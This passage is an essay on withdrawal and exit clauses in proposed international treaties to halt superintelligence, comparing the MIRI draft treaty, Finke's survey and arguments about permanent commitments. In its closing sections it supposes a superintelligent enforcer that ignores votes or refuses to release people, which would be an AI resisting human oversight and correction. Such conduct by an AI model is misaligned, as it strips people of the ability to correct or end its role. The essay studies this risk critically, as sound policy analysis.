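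*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. The draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. It also requires countries to keep any group of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in facilities that a new international agency can monitor.

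The withdrawal article in If Anyone Builds It starts with conventional language, allowing a country to leave if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" and gives 12 months' notice. During that year, it must help the agency certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable. Even then, other countries may take "Protective Actions" against it if credible evidence indicates that it is working towards superintelligence.

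The country judges its own reasons for leaving, which would normally invite abuse. Here it would gain little from abusing the exit, because a country that leaves loses the means to do what the treaty forbids. It regains some independence from the agency, but not the freedom that most countries would want from leaving. A fair objection is that this is hardly an exit, and a government that values the option of leaving may refuse to join.

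Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose similar terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal because one country's departure could start a race. They acknowledge that their conditions go beyond the withdrawal provisions they could readily find in earlier treaties.

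The draft treaty also lets the agency's head change the limits on training, chips and research immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change lapses after thirty days unless a majority of a 15-member council approves it. An emergency suspension of superintelligent enforcement could work the same way, with people rather than the enforcer voting on whether to extend the suspension.

### Finke's shorter notice period

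Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how countries should relax or end a limit on the computing power used to train AI. He surveyed eight international agreements on weapons and the environment, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None set conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mainly dealt with countries that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

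Finke grades seven possible conditions for relaxing the limit, using criteria that include accuracy, or how well a condition tracks whether AI has become safe. Withdrawal for extraordinary events scores well on preserving national sovereignty but poorly on accuracy and verifiability. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but also inaccurate. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the most accurate condition, but nobody yet knows how to define sufficient progress.

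He therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose the conditions. If the countries cannot agree on them within five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. In the meantime, a country can leave on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

That is a third of the draft treaty's notice period, because Finke is worried about a different danger, that a country outside the agreement could acquire enough chips to catch up with the leading members. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so members that had to wait longer before responding could fall behind. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, citing the disputes over such clauses in other treaties. In 2003, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty,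 and many members still do not recognize its withdrawal.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, one of the treaties in his survey, reverses the gold standard's wartime clause. A country that has given notice of withdrawal remains bound during an armed conflict until the conflict ends. War was a good reason to suspend gold payments because governments needed money and could repair the damage afterwards, but a country at war would be most tempted to use nuclear weapons, so war is a bad reason to release it from the ban. Drafters of a commitment enforced by superintelligence therefore could not simply copy the monetary trigger.

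Human verification may be enough for agreements like these. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that the United States and China could verify a slowdown by giving auditors comprehensive access to major AI companies. People would then decide whether a country had kept its word, so a ban on superintelligence would not need superintelligent enforcement.

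The draft treaty's approach would carry over to superintelligent enforcement only in part. One country could leave the treaty under restrictions because the remaining countries would enforce them. If all of humanity dismissed a single enforcer, nobody would remain to enforce any restrictions.

### Should there be an exit at all?

Some people think certain commitments should have no exit. Finke cites Anthony Aguirre, who proposed in 2023 that people should never develop some levels of AI capability, which implies an agreement with no end. The case for having no exit is strong when a single breach would be catastrophic. Humanity might not survive the misuse of an escape clause that releases a lethal technology, though a country can survive a misused monetary clause. If a clause has a 1 percent chance of being misused each year, the chance of at least one misuse in a century is about 63 percent.

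Having no exit is also dangerous. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that the commitment becomes seriously harmful, because circumstances change or because the enforcer misunderstood its task, the chance over a century is again 63 percent. As Finke notes, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the parties end a treaty at any time if all of them consent, so even human treaties without a withdrawal clause have a safeguard against this. A superintelligent enforcer could take away that safeguard, so anyone who wants a commitment without an exit has to be very confident in both the enforcer and the wording.

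Others think an exit must always stay open. The philosopher Philip Pettit, on whom Rost relies, defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily with people, even if its holder never uses it. A kind enforcer that nobody could remove would still dominate people under this definition. People born later would also live under a commitment they had never accepted. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* warns that values written into AI systems today could stay fixed while moral understanding develops.

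This view is persuasive about permanent commitments, but it does not require an immediate exit. If people could leave at any time for any reason, the commitment would mean little, because everyone would expect them to leave when keeping it became difficult. Requiring two votes some years apart would let each generation leave while still restraining a temporary majority. The remaining danger is that the enforcer ignores the votes, which no wording of the exit clause can prevent.

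A third position is that people should make no such commitment, because they should not build a superintelligence until they know how to control one. Scher and colleagues think that halting development is the only acceptable response to the risk that AI takes control from humanity, and that the halt might have to last for decades. They concede that the agreement they propose would forgo useful technology, create some risk of authoritarian abuse, end the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry. They also say governments do not yet have the political will for it.

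Support for slowing down has since grown. Choussat and Khoja report that in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Developing those tools falls far short of agreeing to a halt, and a halt would not settle what people should do once they could build a superintelligence safely.

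For now, the case against binding people to a superintelligent enforcer is stronger than the case for it. Every exit described above depends on an enforcer that accepts being overruled by people it could defeat, and nobody has shown how to build one. Rost says his governance framework is moot if the alignment problem remains unsolved. Britain could leave gold in 1797, repair its finances and return in 1821, but a country whose enforcer refused to release it might have no way to try again.
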